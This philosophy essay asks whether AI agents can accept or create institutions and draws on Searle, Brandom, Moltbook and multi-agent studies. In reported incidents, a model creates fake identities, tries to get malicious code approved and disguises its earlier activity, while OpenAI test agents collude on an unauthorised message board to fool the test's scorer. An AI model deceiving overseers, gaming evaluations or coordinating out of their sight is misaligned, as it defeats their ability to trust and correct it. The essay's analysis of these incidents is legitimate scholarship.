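Crumb's AI manager can take orders and pay bills, but the argument implies that the manager contributes to Crumb's existence about as much as a till contributes to a shop's.

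### Do institutions need a "we"?

Guala and Hindriks would reject the first step. If an institution is a rule that nobody gains by breaking, its participants only have to behave stably and respond to incentives, and software can do both. Searle answered such theories with Hume's example of men rowing a boat together. Each man benefits from keeping time with the others, so their rowing is an equilibrium, but they have not created an institution.

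Hindriks and Guala can reply that they also require participants to represent the rule in symbols. AI systems handle symbols, but whether they meet this requirement depends on what representing is, which Searle complained that Hindriks and Guala had not explained. If a symbol has to mean something to whoever uses it, they also have to ask whether symbols can mean anything to a computer. If it is enough for symbols to guide behaviour in the right way, the merchant's agent probably qualifies already.

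### Chimpanzees and shared plans

Most of the evidence on how much thought collective intentionality requires comes from chimpanzees and children. Searle held that many animals have collective intentionality, and that it can't be reduced to the intentions of individuals. The psychologists Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello objected in 2007 that he credited animals with too much. According to *Evolutionarily primitive social entities* (Kaufmann, 2026), they held that chimpanzees only coordinate their behaviour, and that only humans form intentions together. Human children share, help and inform others, and they learn by imitation to swap roles with a partner. Rakoczy and Tomasello thought collective intentionality was impossible without such activities, which normally lead children into language and later into institutions.

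Kaufmann thinks they mistook a lack of interest for a lack of ability. In a 2013 experiment by Alicia Melis and Tomasello, chimpanzees paid attention to their partner and seemed to know something about the partner's role. Chimpanzees generally prefer to act alone but can cooperate when they need to. In the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast, they hunt in groups, and one may drive the prey towards another. Kaufmann explains this with the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that a shared intention is a set of individual intentions whose plans fit together. If each chimpanzee intends its own part and takes account of the others' parts, they form what Kaufmann calls a "hunting team", without needing language.

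Kaufmann admits that it is very controversial whether the hunters share a plan or just chase the same prey at the same time. A hunting team is also not yet an institution, and Kaufmann leaves status functions aside. The philosopher Robert Wilson argues that some animals assign statuses too, citing how dogs and their relatives mark territory, although a scent mark could simply be a warning.

If Kaufmann is right, collective intentionality requires fairly little of its participants. Crumb's manager can plan its deliveries around a café's opening hours, and the café's software can change its order to suit the van, so their plans fit together much as the hunters' do. Rakoczy and Tomasello's standard is harder for chimpanzees to meet but may be easier for AI systems. A language model can inform others and can act as the buyer in one negotiation and the seller in the next.

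AI systems are therefore strong in the abilities people doubt in chimpanzees, but it is doubtful whether they have wants and beliefs, which chimpanzees seem to have. Hardly anyone denies that a chimpanzee wants the meat. Searle thought it natural to credit apes and dogs with mental states, because we can't otherwise make sense of their behavior and because their bodies are made of much the same stuff as ours. Neither position in the dispute about chimpanzees establishes whether a computer wants or believes anything.

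### Meaning that depends on a reader

The line "40 kg rye flour" on Crumb's invoice is about flour only because people read it that way, so philosophers say it has derived intentionality. Owen's belief that the flour is late is about flour whether or not anyone interprets it, so it has original intentionality. Searle thought computers were like the invoice. In a 2014 exchange with the philosopher Luciano Floridi in The New York Review of Books, he grouped them with books and temperature gauges, as things whose information depends on conscious minds.

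His best-known argument for this is the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in more Chinese, and he uses the rules to work out which shapes to copy and pass back. Unknown to him, the papers contain a story and questions about it. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of them. The rules are a program, and a computer running it would do no more than he does, so he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. If the people outside were bankers, he could write "we will repay the loan in March" in Chinese without knowing that he had mentioned a loan.

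A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system but still would not understand Chinese.

Searle's own ignorance of Chinese may be irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a reply by the philosopher David Cole, who imagines people asking in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not reflect Searle's memories or opinions. If running the program produced a mind, it would be a second mind in his head, and he would not notice it. This reply seems right, but it shows only that a second mind could exist, not that one does.

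Another reply is that the room needs contact with the world. If the computer had a camera and arms, its symbols could be about the things it saw and handled. Searle thought the camera would only send the man more Chinese symbols. Supporters of causal theories of meaning disagree, because they hold that a state inside a system can represent kiwis if it has the right causal connection to them, even if the system is not aware of the connection. These theories fit debts well, even though neither a camera nor a person can see a debt. Owen's thoughts connect to the company's debt through the agreement he signed, the reminders he receives and the payments he makes, and an AI manager could have all of these connections.

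Searle argued that running a program could never be enough for thinking, but he allowed that things other than brains might think. Martians might have minds made of different stuff, he wrote, and which materials would work is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. Even if he was right about programs, a future machine might be able to accept an institution because of how it was physically built.

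### Labels and switches

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (2002) went further and argued that running a program is not even a physical fact about a machine. In principle, pigeons could make up a computer by pecking, because a computer only needs something that people can treat as 0s and 1s. They couldn't make up a carburettor, which has to produce certain physical effects. He claimed that, on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. He thought that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but that a physical state would still be a symbol only for an observer who treated it as one.

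If he was right, an AI-run company would depend on people both to accept it and to interpret the electrical activity in a data centre as computation.

Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects rather than its material, have a good reply about the wall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics such as Ned Block and David Chalmers consider what the machine would have done in other circumstances. A computer running Wordstar would have shown a different letter if the typist had pressed a different key, but nothing like this is true of the wall.

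In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) develop the reply for theories of consciousness. They grant that observers choose the labels and could read the same series of voltages as Beethoven's Fifth or as share prices. But calling a voltage "1" does not open a switch in the circuit. They argue that any computational property that matters to consciousness must stay the same when observers change the labels, and must be detectable by altering one part of the system and watching how the rest responds. Suppose an engineer edits the merchant's records to show that Crumb has missed three payments, and the agent then withdraws its credit. The edit causes the withdrawal whatever the engineer calls the numbers.

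The best answer to the functionalists is that a computer's causal organisation is real but is not the kind that produces a mind. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) presents a version of this answer by the theorist Lerchner. On this view, computation always needs a "mapmaker", a living agent that sorts continuous physical changes into a fixed set of symbols. Computation therefore presupposes a conscious mind and cannot create one. A computer model of a storm does not become a storm at higher resolution, because the two are physically different. Like Searle, Lerchner allows that a machine of some other physical kind might be conscious.

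*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that whether a machine has a mind depends on the causal organisation it really has, and that a difference in material is not by itself a reason to deny it a mind. So the disagreement is partly about whether simulating a mind produces a real one, as simulating an addition produces a real total, or only a model of one, as simulating a storm produces no real rain.

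A program that simulates a sum really computes it, but a program that simulates a storm makes nothing wet. Accepting a debt seems like the sum if it means letting the debt settle what one does, and more like the storm if it has to include an experience of being bound. The claim that programs can never accept anything therefore remains unproven. But functionalists have not shown that today's AI systems have the right organisation either, and Ma and Kanai state that meeting their two criteria is not enough for consciousness.

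The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the contrast between original and derived intentionality. He thought all intentionality is derived, including ours, because we attribute beliefs to people, animals and machines when this helps us predict what they will do. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) proposes a similar test that depends less on the interpreter, under which an AI system is an intentional agent if we have good explanatory reasons to view it as one. By that standard, the merchant's agent probably believes that Crumb pays on time.

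Fourie (2026) writes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that List applies much the same test to firms and courts. Fourie contrasts this with the ethicist Manuel Velasquez's view that only individual people literally have intentions. For Velasquez, a company has only "as if" intentions, either by analogy or because somebody has declared that others must treat it as having them. Delaware's presumption about what an AI agent intends is a declaration of this sort, and it doesn't settle whether Crumb's manager has a mind.

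### Paying because the money is due

Searle thought that, as far as we know, only humans can act on their obligations against their desires. It is unclear how this applies to machines. If computers have no motivation, as he claimed, they have no desires for an obligation to override. But if training gives an AI system something like desires, it might pay its debts only because training rewarded it for doing so. The same suspicion could apply to people. Parents praise children for keeping promises, but we don't conclude that adults keep promises to get praise, because how someone acquired a habit doesn't settle why they act on it now.

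Suppose Crumb's manager has instructions to keep costs down, and it pays the flour merchant on the day the bill is due. It may pay on time only to avoid a late fee. To find out, Ruth could remove the fee and any chance that anyone would notice a missed payment, then see whether the manager still paid. She could also have the merchant cancel the debt but keep sending reminders, and see whether the manager stopped paying. If its payments depended on the debt and not on the fee or the reminders, it would be treating the debt as a reason to pay, at least in its behaviour.

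Kant distinguished acting in accordance with duty from acting from duty. In his example, a shopkeeper charges a child the fair price because honesty is good for business. Fourie uses the distinction to separate legal agency from moral agency, since the law is concerned with what people do to one another, not with their motives. The flour merchant can likewise be content if Crumb pays only to protect its credit. Searle needs more, because he thinks a debt gives people a reason to pay that does not depend on what they want.

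Language models raise a further difficulty because they are first trained to predict the next word in mostly human-written text. When someone asks a model about an unpaid bill, it may write "we must pay what we owe" only because a conscientious manager would probably write that. An actor could say the same line without paying anyone. Crumb's manager does pay, but perhaps it does so by predicting what a conscientious manager would do and then doing it.

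A system that follows a duty should act differently from one that predicts how people with that duty act, in cases where people often fail to meet it. Suppose that most small firms in the training text leave a supplier's bill unpaid when nobody chases them. A system that reproduced what people usually do would leave the bill unpaid, while one that followed the duty would pay it. What counts as a mistake would also differ. Someone who breaks a promise has something to put right, but a pure predictor makes no mistake by breaking a promise if that was the likely outcome.

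Crumb's manager could pass all of these tests without having any experience of obligation, and its own account of its reasons would be weak evidence. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) cites work by Lindsey, who inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and checked how this affected their reports about themselves. The models had some awareness of their own states, but it was highly unreliable.

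### Holding one another to account

The American philosopher Robert Brandom explains status in terms of commitments and entitlements, without starting from anybody's inner life. On his account, people who assert something take on a commitment, including a responsibility to give reasons for it. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) gives some of his examples. Someone who says that a figure is rectangular is also committed to saying that it is a polygon. Seeing a red sky in the morning entitles someone to say that a storm is likely, although a rising barometer may be a reason to withhold that conclusion. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, much as players keep score in a game.

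The score can change regardless of what the players think. Brandom gives the example of eighteenth-century Britain, where taking "the queen's shilling" from a recruiting officer counted as enlisting. Recruiters in disguise tricked men into accepting the coin, and those men had enlisted whether they knew it or not. They had a recruit's duties because others treated them as having those duties and could punish them for running away.

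Brandom traces the general idea to Hegel, who held that authority depends on mutual recognition. Two parties have authority only because each treats the other as having it. Brandom compares this to being a good chess player. A player can choose whose opinion to respect, perhaps a club member's or a grandmaster's, but she can't choose what that person will think of her play.

If Brandom is right, AI systems might be able to have or grant a status without original intentionality, but they would need to hold one another to account. This takes three abilities. Each must be able to challenge the other. If Crumb's manager reports that the flour arrived damp, the merchant's agent should be able to ask for evidence, and to reduce the bill if the evidence is good. Each must also be able to refuse, since an agent that gives credit to every applicant is not judging any of them. Each must also answer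 for its own commitments, by giving reasons for what it did and bearing the consequences if it fails.

Brandom thought a parrot that squawks "that's red" at red things does not meet this standard. It responds to the right objects, but it does not know that red things are coloured or that they are not green, so it has not committed itself to anything. Unlike the parrot, language models are good at working out what follows from a claim, but they are worse at answering for what they say. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's account to describe models that claim more than their evidence supports. Readers then base further conclusions on those claims, and nobody holds the models accountable.

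Fenoglio thinks the problem is an AI system's position in social practices. When a person talks with a language model, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people bear responsibility, and the model's words count for something only if people take them up. To have a status of its own, a system would need a place in a practice where others could challenge it, punish it and withdraw its entitlements. Making a model more capable would not bring it closer to having such a place, but Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems one.

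This description fits a chatbot better than the merchant's agent. The agent and Crumb's manager each keep track of whether the other meets its obligations. If Crumb pays late, the agent can give it less time to pay, and if the agent sends bad flour, the manager can buy elsewhere. But when either makes a costly mistake, a company loses the money, and ultimately so do its owners. Crumb's manager also could not sue the merchant without Northgate Bread.

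Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that agency has no single threshold, and that AI systems can respond to norms and institutions without acting as human adults do. That seems a sensible way to think about the merchant's agent, which can challenge and refuse but can hardly be held accountable for anything. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, agree with Fenoglio that agency depends on social accountability. They warn that developers have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because people can then blame the models.

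An AI system can respond to a challenge without answering it. Fourie describes a recent cybersecurity test in which the UK's AI Security Institute studied Anthropic's then-unreleased Mythos 5. The model created several fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. It evidently registered the challenge but treated it as an obstacle rather than a demand for reasons.

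Even an AI system that could do everything Brandom's account requires would face an objection that goes back to Hegel. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), a master forces a bondsman to recognise him, but the recognition is worth little to him because he does not regard the bondsman as someone whose judgement counts. Recognition from an AI system seems worth even less if the company that wants it has trained the system to give it, because the company then chooses both who judges it and what the judgement is.

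People also learn their respect for property and contracts from others, but nobody can control the result in detail, and some people grow up to reject what they learned. An AI system's recognition is likewise worth more if the system could have withheld it. The merchant wants its agent to turn away bad payers, and Crumb had no part in the agent's training, so other suppliers can learn something about Crumb from the agent's willingness to give it credit. They would learn less if the agent and Crumb's manager ran on the same model, because a flaw that led one to overrate Crumb might affect both.

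### Three senses of acceptance

Some of this disagreement arises because "accept" can mean several things. Owen may feel that it is right for Northgate Bread to pay its debts. He may feel nothing in particular but take the fact that the company owes the money as a reason to pay. Or he may just pay every month, for whatever reason. The theories differ in which of these they need:

| Sense of acceptance | What it takes | Which theories need it | Could an AI system do it? |
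|---|---|---|---|
| Felt endorsement | A conscious feeling that the institution is right | None of the main theories of how institutions exist; it matters more to critics such as Leezenberg, who want to tell consent from resignation | Only if it can be conscious |
| Treating a status as a reason | Letting a right or duty settle what to do, and regarding breaches as mistakes | Searle's, which also requires original intentionality; Hart's, for officials; Brandom's, which looks for it in how parties hold one another to account | For Searle, not just by running a program; for Brandom, only if it can answer for its commitments |
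| Reliable compliance | Doing what the status requires, from any motive | Guala and Hindriks's, together with expectations about what others will do; Stotts's, as part of copying a role; Hart's, for ordinary citizens | Yes |

Searle moves between the last two senses because he needs the weaker one to cover dictatorships. If compliance is enough for acceptance, an AI system that pays the general's levy has done as much as many of the general's subjects. Searle could still exclude it, but only because he thinks it has no mind.

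On Hart's account, what is required of an AI system depends on its job. It makes little difference to the legal system whether Owen or a piece of software pays the levy, but officials must do more than comply. Suppose one program at the registry decided which companies to register, and a second program began registering companies that had not paid the fee. If the first program just kept to its own rule, it would be complying. If it objected to the new entries and refused to rely on them, it would be doing what Hart expected of an official, whether or not it felt anything.

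## What rules and offices have AI systems set up among themselves?

The registry with two programs is imaginary, but AI agents have already made rules for one another and objected when other agents broke them. People usually helped make these rules, either by writing them or by designing the game that rewarded them. For each rule, it matters who made it and whether it is more than a habit.

Four tests help to tell an institution from a habit. Something must have a status that lets it do more than its physical features allow, as a registrar's entry does. Rights or duties must come with that status. The arrangement must survive when new members replace the old ones. Breaking a rule must bring some sanction. A fifth test is whether the arrangement can run without people supplying its computers and power. This test concerns whose institution it is, since whoever runs the computers can turn them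 off. An arrangement could fail it and still be an institution.

### Rules that programmers wrote

Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, were writing Searle's formula into software well before today's language models. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, put "counts as" rules, including rules for changing rules, into formal logic, so that a program could work out whether a government's vote to change a law counted as a valid change. Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021), in *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, use the example of a bookshop for programs, where making a transfer counts as paying. They observed that in most such systems "payment" was little more than a label, so a program written to get a book by paying for it could not get one in a library, where the way to get a book has a different name. Drawing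 on Ferraris as well as Searle, they proposed recording what each status is for, so that the program could look it up.

Programmers wrote the enforcement too. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), one common design had guardian programs that watched the others and could fine or exclude offenders. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) mentions another system, AMELI, which enforced an institution's rules from outside, regardless of how the participating programs worked internally. This work had little practical effect. Boer and Sileno (2018), in *Institutional Metaphors for Designing Large-Scale Distributed AI*, could think of no useful system that combined several kinds of intelligent behaviour in this way. In Bob's bookshop, a transfer counts as a payment because a programmer wrote that rule, so the programs apply a status they had no part in creating.

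Newer simulations let agents make laws. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), language-model agents that share a fishery propose laws, written as computer code, and vote on them. A law that passes binds the whole group and can exile one of the voters. *Emergence World* (2026) puts agents in a simulated town with a five-article constitution, which they can amend if 70 per cent of them vote in favour. The outcome depends heavily on the model. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that a town of ten Gemini agents kept them all, though with fighting and damage to property towards the end, while a town of ten Grok agents lost them all within four days. A third town, running GPT-5-mini, also lost all ten agents, but with little violence.

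The agents in these worlds make laws, but people wrote the rule that a proposal with enough votes is law, which Hart would call the first rule of recognition. In the fishery, the laws are also executable, so the software puts each one into effect once it passes, and no agent has to be persuaded to enforce it.

### A convention that nobody chose

Agents can also arrive at a rule that nobody wrote. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language-model agents play a naming game. The standard version has 24 agents, all running on the same model. The experimenters pair two at random, and each agent picks a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they don't, both lose 50. Each agent can see what happened in its last five games but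 isn't told that it belongs to a group.

At first the agents rarely match. But they nearly always keep their letter after a match and switch after a mismatch, so a letter that does well early on spreads. In three of the four models, the whole group was using a single letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

The herders in Guala and Hindriks's valley had a riverbed to guide them, but nothing in the game marks one letter as the right one. Groups still favoured certain letters more often than luck would explain, even when single agents with no history showed no preference. The reason emerged in a version with only two letters, Q and M. One model's agents that had tried M and then Q, and failed both times, went back to M in 85 per cent of cases. Those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only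 45 per cent. Testing an agent before it had played anyone would not have revealed this bias.

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn a settled convention. They started with groups that had only ever used one letter and added agents that always used the other. The share of these committed agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. In one model, the group dropped the weaker letter without any committed agents. An earlier experiment with people had put the threshold at about 25 per cent. If the same holds for weightier conventions, a rule among AI agents could be far easier or far harder to overturn than a human one, and replacing the model might turn one kind into the other.

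The four models are now old, and a shared letter is a minimal institution. It has something like a status, since it earns points only because other agents choose it, but no agent is entitled to have another choose it. The experimenters also supplied the points and told each agent to collect as many as it could. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that convergence does not prove that a group has a norm, because a norm also needs shared expectations. Agents can hardly have such expectations of a group if they do not know they are in one.

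### Agents that punish

The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that a norm is more secure if people also punish those who fail to punish offenders, which he called a metanorm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami in which language-model agents developed metanorms. But in two of the ten runs where the researchers' instructions made the agents very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated, and they punished anyone who punished cheating. The researchers attributed this to agents judging that punishing cheaters "disrupted order".

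Being able to punish one another does not always make AI agents cooperate more. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone, and human players usually pay in more if they can spend money to punish those who contribute little. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such increase among language-model agents of any size. Being punished in one round also barely predicted whether an agent would punish someone in the next, so there was little sign of revenge.

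A model's training data probably includes descriptions of public goods games, so an agent told that it is playing one may copy what players do in the textbooks. *In Search of Machine Normativity* raises this worry and adds that the wording of the instructions can determine what the agents treat as at stake. These studies show that agents can enforce a norm when given the means, but they provide much less evidence about whether agents would set up enforcement unprompted.

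### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where only AI agents may post, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and to be discussing a private language. *Moltbook's new society*, an essay published in Engelsberg Ideas in the forum's first week, said that machines were generating norms "without human participation".

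People were taking part all along. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), an agent's owner writes the files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. The owner can also tell the agent to post something right away, and Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for signs of this in the timing of posts. An agent left to itself wakes on a timer every few hours, so the gaps between its posts should be fairly even. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps by their average length. The result was below 0.5 for 15.3 per cent of agents, which suggested they were running on their timers, and above 1 for 54.8 per cent, which suggested human prompting. Li also traced six sensations, including the religion, to the accounts that started them, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous.

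The method is rough because a server fault can make an agent post irregularly, and an owner can dictate posts that go out on schedule. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low. Even an agent that posts exactly on schedule is working from its owner's files. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study based on interviews with Moltbook users, quotes one agent describing the arrangement: "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". The agent's owner had configured it, but its description matches what the owners reported.

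In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found very little that resembled a society. More than 90% of the agents who started a thread never returned to it. Agents could downvote comments, but only 1,084 comments received a downvote. The platform's own rules had more effect. Agents' behaviour changed immediately when the platform changed a hard limit, such as how often they could post. But they ignored its advice to upvote good posts until this became a step in the checklist they fetched and carried out every half hour.

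There is some evidence that agents form and uphold norms. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), named after the software that runs most of the agents, found that posts with risky instructions drew more replies upholding a norm, such as warnings. This looks like the start of social control, though a warning achieves little if the agent that posted the instructions never returns to read it. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, cites a study that found agents specialising in roles and forming norms, but succeeding in only 6.7 per cent of their attempts to solve tasks together. Ruan's own audit divided the work of a society's institutions into 64 functions and found at most 19 per cent of them in the OpenClaw ecosystem, mostly as technical infrastructure that no one was using for governance.

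### Owners, holds and vetoes

A much stronger case arose among agents that were not supposed to form a society. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test, each on its own task. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they worked together mainly on fooling the test's automated scorer, but a group with a dishonest purpose can still have rules and officers.

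OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the chief scientist of the safety lab Redwood Research examine the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the agents came to mark their messages with words such as HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner". Roughly, agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal, and an owner made the decisions about a shared file or project.

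In one episode, a team depended on a file that belonged to an agent the investigators call B. The file vanished and B did not answer. Another agent, D, had a copy but hesitated to restore it. In its written reasoning, D asked whether breaking the rule that only one agent could write the file was worse than having no file. It recalled that a third agent had once waited before stepping in, and decided to do the same. D announced a countdown and, when nobody vetoed, replaced the file. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off making changes itself.

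Another agent considered emailing a person outside the test to ask for access to some data, and asked the board for consent or a veto. An agent that thought the email was manipulative vetoed it, and the first agent dropped the idea. Agents also drew conclusions from what the rules left out. One noticed that no HOLD covered what it wanted to do and took this to mean it could go ahead, as a citizen might when no law forbids something.

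The system often failed. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had changed a file despite its HOLD. It concluded that whoever did it must be reckless or malicious, and decided to restore the file and post a veto.

The agents had offices as well as rules. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger allowance of computing time introduced itself, and PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes so that this successor could continue the work. The successor sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and many recipients passed work on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received a task that traced back to the successor.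 Other agents coordinated other projects. No agent had given the successor the right to hand out work. It became a coordinator because others treated it as one, which is roughly how Searle's Sally becomes the boss.

For some assignments, coordinators wanted volunteers to run experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run one, reasoning that "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to "please honor commit", pointing out that it had already spoiled its chances of passing. KAM1196A was still reluctant, but it apparently ran the experiment eventually.

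Practices spread among the agents by imitation. On 9 July, one agent set up the first personal mailbox but never received a message in it. A few hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time it caught on. More inboxes appeared over the following hours. One agent examined an existing inbox, copied its design, and gathered 124 entries in its own. The agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys on 13 July, after one had accidentally posted under another's name, much as the managers of an A-corp would. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, as people do with signatures on paper.

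### How far to trust the record

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. They gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators caught these agents making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents they were studying. They warn that their findings may exaggerate how well the agents in the transcripts coordinated, and they cannot rule out that the agents doing the reading lied to them. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, and it limited how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote word for word.

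These problems affect some findings more than others. One agent did send another the plea to honour a commitment, however either of them understood it. Claims about why agents obeyed are less certain, because they rely on the reasoning agents wrote before acting, which can differ from what caused their behaviour. It is also hard to tell how typical the best episodes are, because the investigators chose them from a huge record with help from software that may have been biased towards good stories.

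### Bound by their own conventions, or just coordinating?

In *The Hermon Moment*, the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum (2026) calls what happened on the board "self-transcendence", meaning that a group produces an order which its own members then experience as if it came from outside. If he is right, the physicist's term "self-organisation" is too weak. A queue, for example, consists only of the people standing in it, but anyone who arrives finds it already there and has to go to the back. Similarly, agents created the practice of holds and vetoes by using it, and later arrivals found it in force.

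Grinbaum distinguishes the message board, a place to store text, from "the Board", the social order that grew up on it. He treats the Board as a thing in its own right because nobody designed it, it outlasted particular agents, it had different roles within a single whole, and its demands changed what agents did. Some agents took concerns about others' conduct to the board rather than to any human. He doesn't claim that the Board was a person or had any moral authority. It had no settled membership or decision procedure, and nobody could hold it responsible.

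Grinbaum's title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels bind themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon before committing a great sin. He expects people to retell the history of the Board in the same way, with a founding moment that never took place. The first message on the main board was a request for help with a task, and no agent ever declared that holds or vetoes would count for anything. This is another difficulty for Searle's later theory, which traces all institutional facts to declarations.

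A sceptic can say that most of this is only coordination. When two agents change the same file, both may lose their work, so each gains by respecting a HOLD if the others do. The herders' riverbed and the speckled wood butterfly's patch of sunlight work in the same way. To show that there was more to it, researchers would have to make the agents' expectations observable and remove one suspected cause at a time, as *Behavior is Not Enough* recommends, and they can't do that for an event that is already over.

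KAM1196A's behaviour seems harder to explain this way, since it kept its promise and got nothing in return. But it thought it had probably failed already, so it had little to lose. It may also have taken the other agent's message as an instruction, as Wijk and colleagues note. One researcher told them that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single model, so the pressure to keep the promise probably came from an agent much like KAM1196A.

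D's behaviour is harder for the sceptic to explain. Replacing the file at once would have suited the whole team, but D waited because the file was B's to write, and it looked for a precedent before overriding the ownership rule. It may only have feared a clash if B returned, but it still weighed the rule against the good that breaking it would do, as people usually do with a right. So the agents do seem to have had simple rights and duties, though only a few episodes provide evidence that they treated these as binding and not merely useful.

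### Scoring the cases

| Case | Who made the rules | Status beyond physical function | Rights or duties | Survives turnover | Sanctions | Runs without human hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed institutions | Programmers | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the rules are in the software | Yes, in many designs | No |
| Simulated towns and fisheries | People wrote the framework, agents the laws | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, including exile | No |
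| Naming game | Agents, in a game that people designed | Barely | No | Not shown | Only lost points, which the experimenters set | No |
| Punishment games | Agents, with options that people supplied | No | Perhaps a duty to punish | Unclear | Yes, with mixed effects | No |
| Moltbook | Mostly the platform and the agents' owners | Little beyond what the platform provides | Hardly any | The platform's rules do | Occasional warnings | No |
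| OpenAI message board | Agents, using words and habits from training | Yes | Yes, though agents often ignored them | Yes, for several days | Weak | No |

The turnover score for the OpenAI board is based on more than one handover. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators at the time. The investigators think an outside process shut them down. Traffic fell sharply, but the remaining agents introduced signatures the next day, and a later group that came across the board adopted the practice from them.

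Sanctions are the weakest part of the board's record. In the episodes the investigators recount, an agent that ignored a HOLD risked drawing a complaint and having its change undone, and one that wavered over a promise came under pressure. The agents could hardly exclude an offender while any agent could post under any name. Signatures might have changed this by letting agents agree to disregard an offender's key, but the agents had only just begun using them.

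No case passes the last test, although the message board came back after people removed it once. OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July while repairing its systems, and within two days agents in the new test began leaving one another messages again. Some of them may have learned to do this in training, since OpenAI has said that agents were already using such boards during training in May.

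## Could institutions go on among AI systems alone?

OpenAI's agents maintained their holds and vetoes for days without anyone's permission, but on computers that OpenAI owned. Thought experiments can remove more of the human support. In one, people vanish and a payment ledger keeps running. In another, people stay but refuse a currency that AI-run companies still use with one another. In a third, AI systems create an office that no person has ever recognised. The theories of acceptance, incentives and records give different answers about whether an institution exists in these cases, and sometimes the same answer for different reasons.

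### A ledger with nobody left

One night everyone on earth vanishes. The bank's software keeps running because its data centre has its own solar panels. On the first of the month it takes 500 euros from Northgate Bread's account and adds them to the bank's, as it always has. Has the company paid an instalment?

Searle would say that there is no longer a debt to pay, because nobody is left to recognise it, not even sleepers who would do so if they woke. Some facts about the past would still be true. Searle points out in Smith and Searle that once the New York Yankees had won the 1998 World Series, they were its winners "for all time and for all contexts". It would also remain true that Northgate Bread once borrowed 30,000 euros, although nobody would have a right to the money or a duty to repay it.

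Guala and Hindriks should reach the same conclusion for a different reason. An equilibrium needs players who could act differently but would be worse off if they did. The payment software is not such a player, because it follows a fixed schedule and has nothing to gain or lose. The rules remain, as the riverbed would if the herders left, but there are no players for them to coordinate.

Ferraris has the best case for saying the debt survives, because the loan agreement and the register still exist. The new entries are harder for him to explain, because he counts a machine's acts only if it acts for someone, and after that night the bank's machines act for no one. He would apparently have to say that the old debt still exists but the monthly transfers don't count as payments, in which case Northgate Bread would owe the same sum for ever.

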